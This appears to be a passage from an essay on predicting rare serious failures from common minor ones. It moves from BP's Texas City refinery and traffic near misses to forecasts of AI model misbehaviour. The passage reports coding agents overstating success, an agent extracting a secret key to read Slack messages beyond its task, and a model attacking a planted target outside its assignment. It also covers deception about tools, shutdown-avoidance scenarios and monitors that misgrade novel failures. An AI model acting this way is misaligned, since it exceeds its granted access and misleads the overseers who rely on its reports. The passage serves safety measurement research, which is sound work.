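BP's executives were counting the wrong kind of accident for judging the risk of an explosion. In Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, the board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, explains that BP judged safety by injuries to individuals, from things like slips, falls and vehicle accidents. A company can reduce those injuries by improving floors, footwear and driving while neglecting the valves, gauges, alarms and operator training that help prevent explosions.

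Suppose, for example, that slips and vehicle accidents at a plant cause 100 minor injuries and an average of 0.2 deaths a year, while explosions cause an average of 0.5 deaths. A safety campaign then halves the slips and vehicle accidents, but cuts to maintenance double the risk of an explosion. Minor injuries fall to 50, so a manager who assumed a fixed ratio of deaths to minor injuries would expect average deaths to fall from 0.7 to 0.35 a year, but they would rise to 1.1.

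The federal workplace safety regulator also relied on injury rates, focusing its inspections on sites where they were high, according to one of the board's investigators quoted in Oil & Gas Journal. It had carried out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998.

BP's executives were watching minor injuries, but better warnings were available. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) quotes the board's finding that the refinery had had 23 deaths in the previous 30 years and many releases of hazardous material. Those releases were a usable sideband, because a release that doesn't ignite has much more in common with an explosion than a sprained ankle does.

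### Near misses on the road

Traffic engineers can choose a minor event that is physically closer to the serious one. For example, they can film a junction and measure the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. A crash corresponds to a gap of zero. The engineers fit an extreme value model, of the general type described earlier, to the smallest gaps and extend it to zero.

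In an invented example, vehicles at one junction miss each other by less than 1.5 seconds 100 times a month, by less than 1 second ten times, and by less than half a second once. If the pattern continues, there will be a crash every ten months on average, or six in five years. Engineers can check that prediction against police records, but a developer worried about a one-in-ten-million failure has no such record to consult. Even the engineers' check is weak, because six recorded crashes would be compatible with a true five-year average anywhere between 2 and 13.

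Near misses and crashes can be measured on the same physical scale without sharing a cause. In many near misses, a driver sees the danger and brakes, but a driver who has fallen asleep could crash without first adding to the near misses. With automated vehicles, a software update may also change how near misses relate to crashes, which would make earlier crash records a poor check on the model.

### Forecasts checked against ChatGPT traffic

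Developers of language models have begun similar checks. In the simulations described earlier, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write replies in old conversations with GPT-5.2, and used these replies to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They checked the forecasts by applying the same automated graders to about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The table shows results for seven of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

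| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
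| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the real rate. The other five were all too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety test. Three of these five are in the table, and a fourth is the forecast for calculator hacking mentioned earlier.

Scarce data may explain part of this. If the forecast for extremism used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 was based on two or three replies.

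Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 gave a better forecast for nine of the 20 behaviours, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that their simulation's forecasts were more accurate on average. But the simulation did better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For instance, it correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple.

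The researchers took precautions similar to the physicists' blinding. They registered forecasts before the model's release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The blinding was useful, but it didn't prevent ordinary mistakes such as copying one of GPT-5.2's rates incorrectly, which the researchers later found had made their method look better.

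They also traced most of the largest errors to the simulated environment, which did not behave quite like the real ChatGPT. These errors remained when GPT-5.4 replayed its own conversations, where the users' messages could not have been the cause. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will type.

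Repeating the check has proved difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety testing, says the company could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the rates seen in actual use because it had changed its simulation too much. OpenAI did test the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

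The rarest behaviour in the GPT-5.4 comparison occurred in one reply in 45,000, or about 15 times in 700,000 conversations. The grave failures in the invented four-cell example were more than 200 times rarer, so a sample of that size would be too small to tell a good forecast of them from a bad one.

### From hard prompts to ordinary ones

These forecasts estimate the rate of each behaviour from examples of the same behaviour in similar conversations, rather than inferring rare failures from common ones. Williams and colleagues also included a method that comes closer to that kind of inference, mainly as a baseline for the simulation to beat.

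Before a release, OpenAI tests each model on "challenging prompts", real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Failures are common on these prompts and rare in ordinary use. For each of nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers related the two rates by

log q = α log x + β

where x is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and q is the rate in ordinary use. They found α and β from three earlier models, then used GPT-5.4's result on the challenging prompts to predict its rate in use.

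Seven of the nine predictions were within roughly a factor of two. The other two were far too low, and both were for categories where the test results had looked most reassuring because GPT-5.4 had not failed on any of the challenging prompts. For non-violent wrongdoing, the predicted rate was 0.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 11.4. For extremism, the predicted rate was 0.1 and the actual rate was 4.6.

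The challenging prompts also did poorly at predicting whether a model would be better or worse than the one before. Across three releases, the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, compared with 12 for the simulation. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent on the challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in use.

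I think this is probably because the prompts are hard in the ways that made older models fail, and a new model may have new weaknesses.

### Comparisons that outsiders can make

People outside an AI company can't usually see its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried using WildChat, a public dataset, instead. They had five OpenAI models write replies in about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in real use.

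The predictions for the three most recent models were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95 per cent of all the predictions were within a factor of 11. That is surprisingly accurate for predictions based on conversations two or three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely connected with tool use and long tasks than for the rest. Few WildChat conversations involve either, and about two-thirds of those in the sample contain no more than two user messages.

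Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts, mostly everyday requests, to 15 models from four companies, and had another model flag any reply it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception and resisting oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

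This could mean that models with fewer everyday failings are also less prone to serious ones, as with the mines. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest the agreement could also arise because Petri's overall scores depend largely on everyday failings. They say they don't know which explanation is right. Even if the first is correct, a developer could use the agreement to rank models by safety but not to estimate how often the safest one fails.

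### Minor and serious misbehaviour by coding agents

OpenAI grades misbehaviour by its coding agents on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Most cases at levels 1 and 2 involve behaviour such as overstating success. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, each redid the last step of every task in a simulation.

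| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 | 34 |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor flags for each serious one | about 145 | about 217 |

These figures allow a small ABCD test, which OpenAI did not run, with model and severity as the two variables. If the ratio of minor to serious flags had been the same for both models, Astra would have had about 51 serious flags. It had 34, so κ was about 0.67. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 9. The actual difference was 17, so it is hard to tell whether the ratio changed. Either way, the prediction was fairly close, and it overestimated the number of serious flags, which is the safer direction.

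Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. One of the level 3 cases OpenAI describes was of this type. Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. A developer who watched only the total number of minor flags would have missed the increase in the kind most relevant to that failure, much as BP's executives did.

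An earlier pair of models gave a different pattern. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always at low severity. The rate at level 3 was 0.01 per cent for both. (The scale has changed between reports, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those for Sol and Astra.)

The simulation predicted that Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 had, and OpenAI reports that later monitoring of its staff's real use found increases similar in size to those predicted. This is better evidence than another simulation would be, although it concerns a known kind of failure in the same type of work.

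For Astra, serious flags were about 217 times rarer than minor ones. If level 4 flags were rarer than level 3 flags by the same factor, they would occur in about one task in 350,000. None of the 54,218 tasks had a level 4 flag, but the sample is too small to test this estimate. By the rule of three, it shows only that the rate is probably below one in 18,000.

That step has a deeper problem, because OpenAI reserves level 4 for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. An agent may do as much damage by deleting files carelessly as by deleting them to avoid being shut down, but the causes differ. Counts of careless deletions would therefore be of little use for predicting deliberate ones, for the same reason that BP's counts of slips were of little use for predicting explosions.

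The scale also has to work for failures nobody has seen before. To test this, OpenAI removed the description of one type of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still graded 95 per cent of known level 3 cases as at least level 2, but it graded fewer than half as level 3. So a new kind of serious failure might be recorded as minor, and people at the company mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4.

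Results from one type of work may not carry over to another either. In the staff coding tasks, Sol had a serious flag about once in 740 tasks. OpenAI also tested Sol without its production safeguards on some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. At its highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target 55.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose these problems to be as provoking as possible, so the figure is not a forecast for ordinary use. But difficult problems from the same benchmark had been central to a real incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI developed the test only after that incident.
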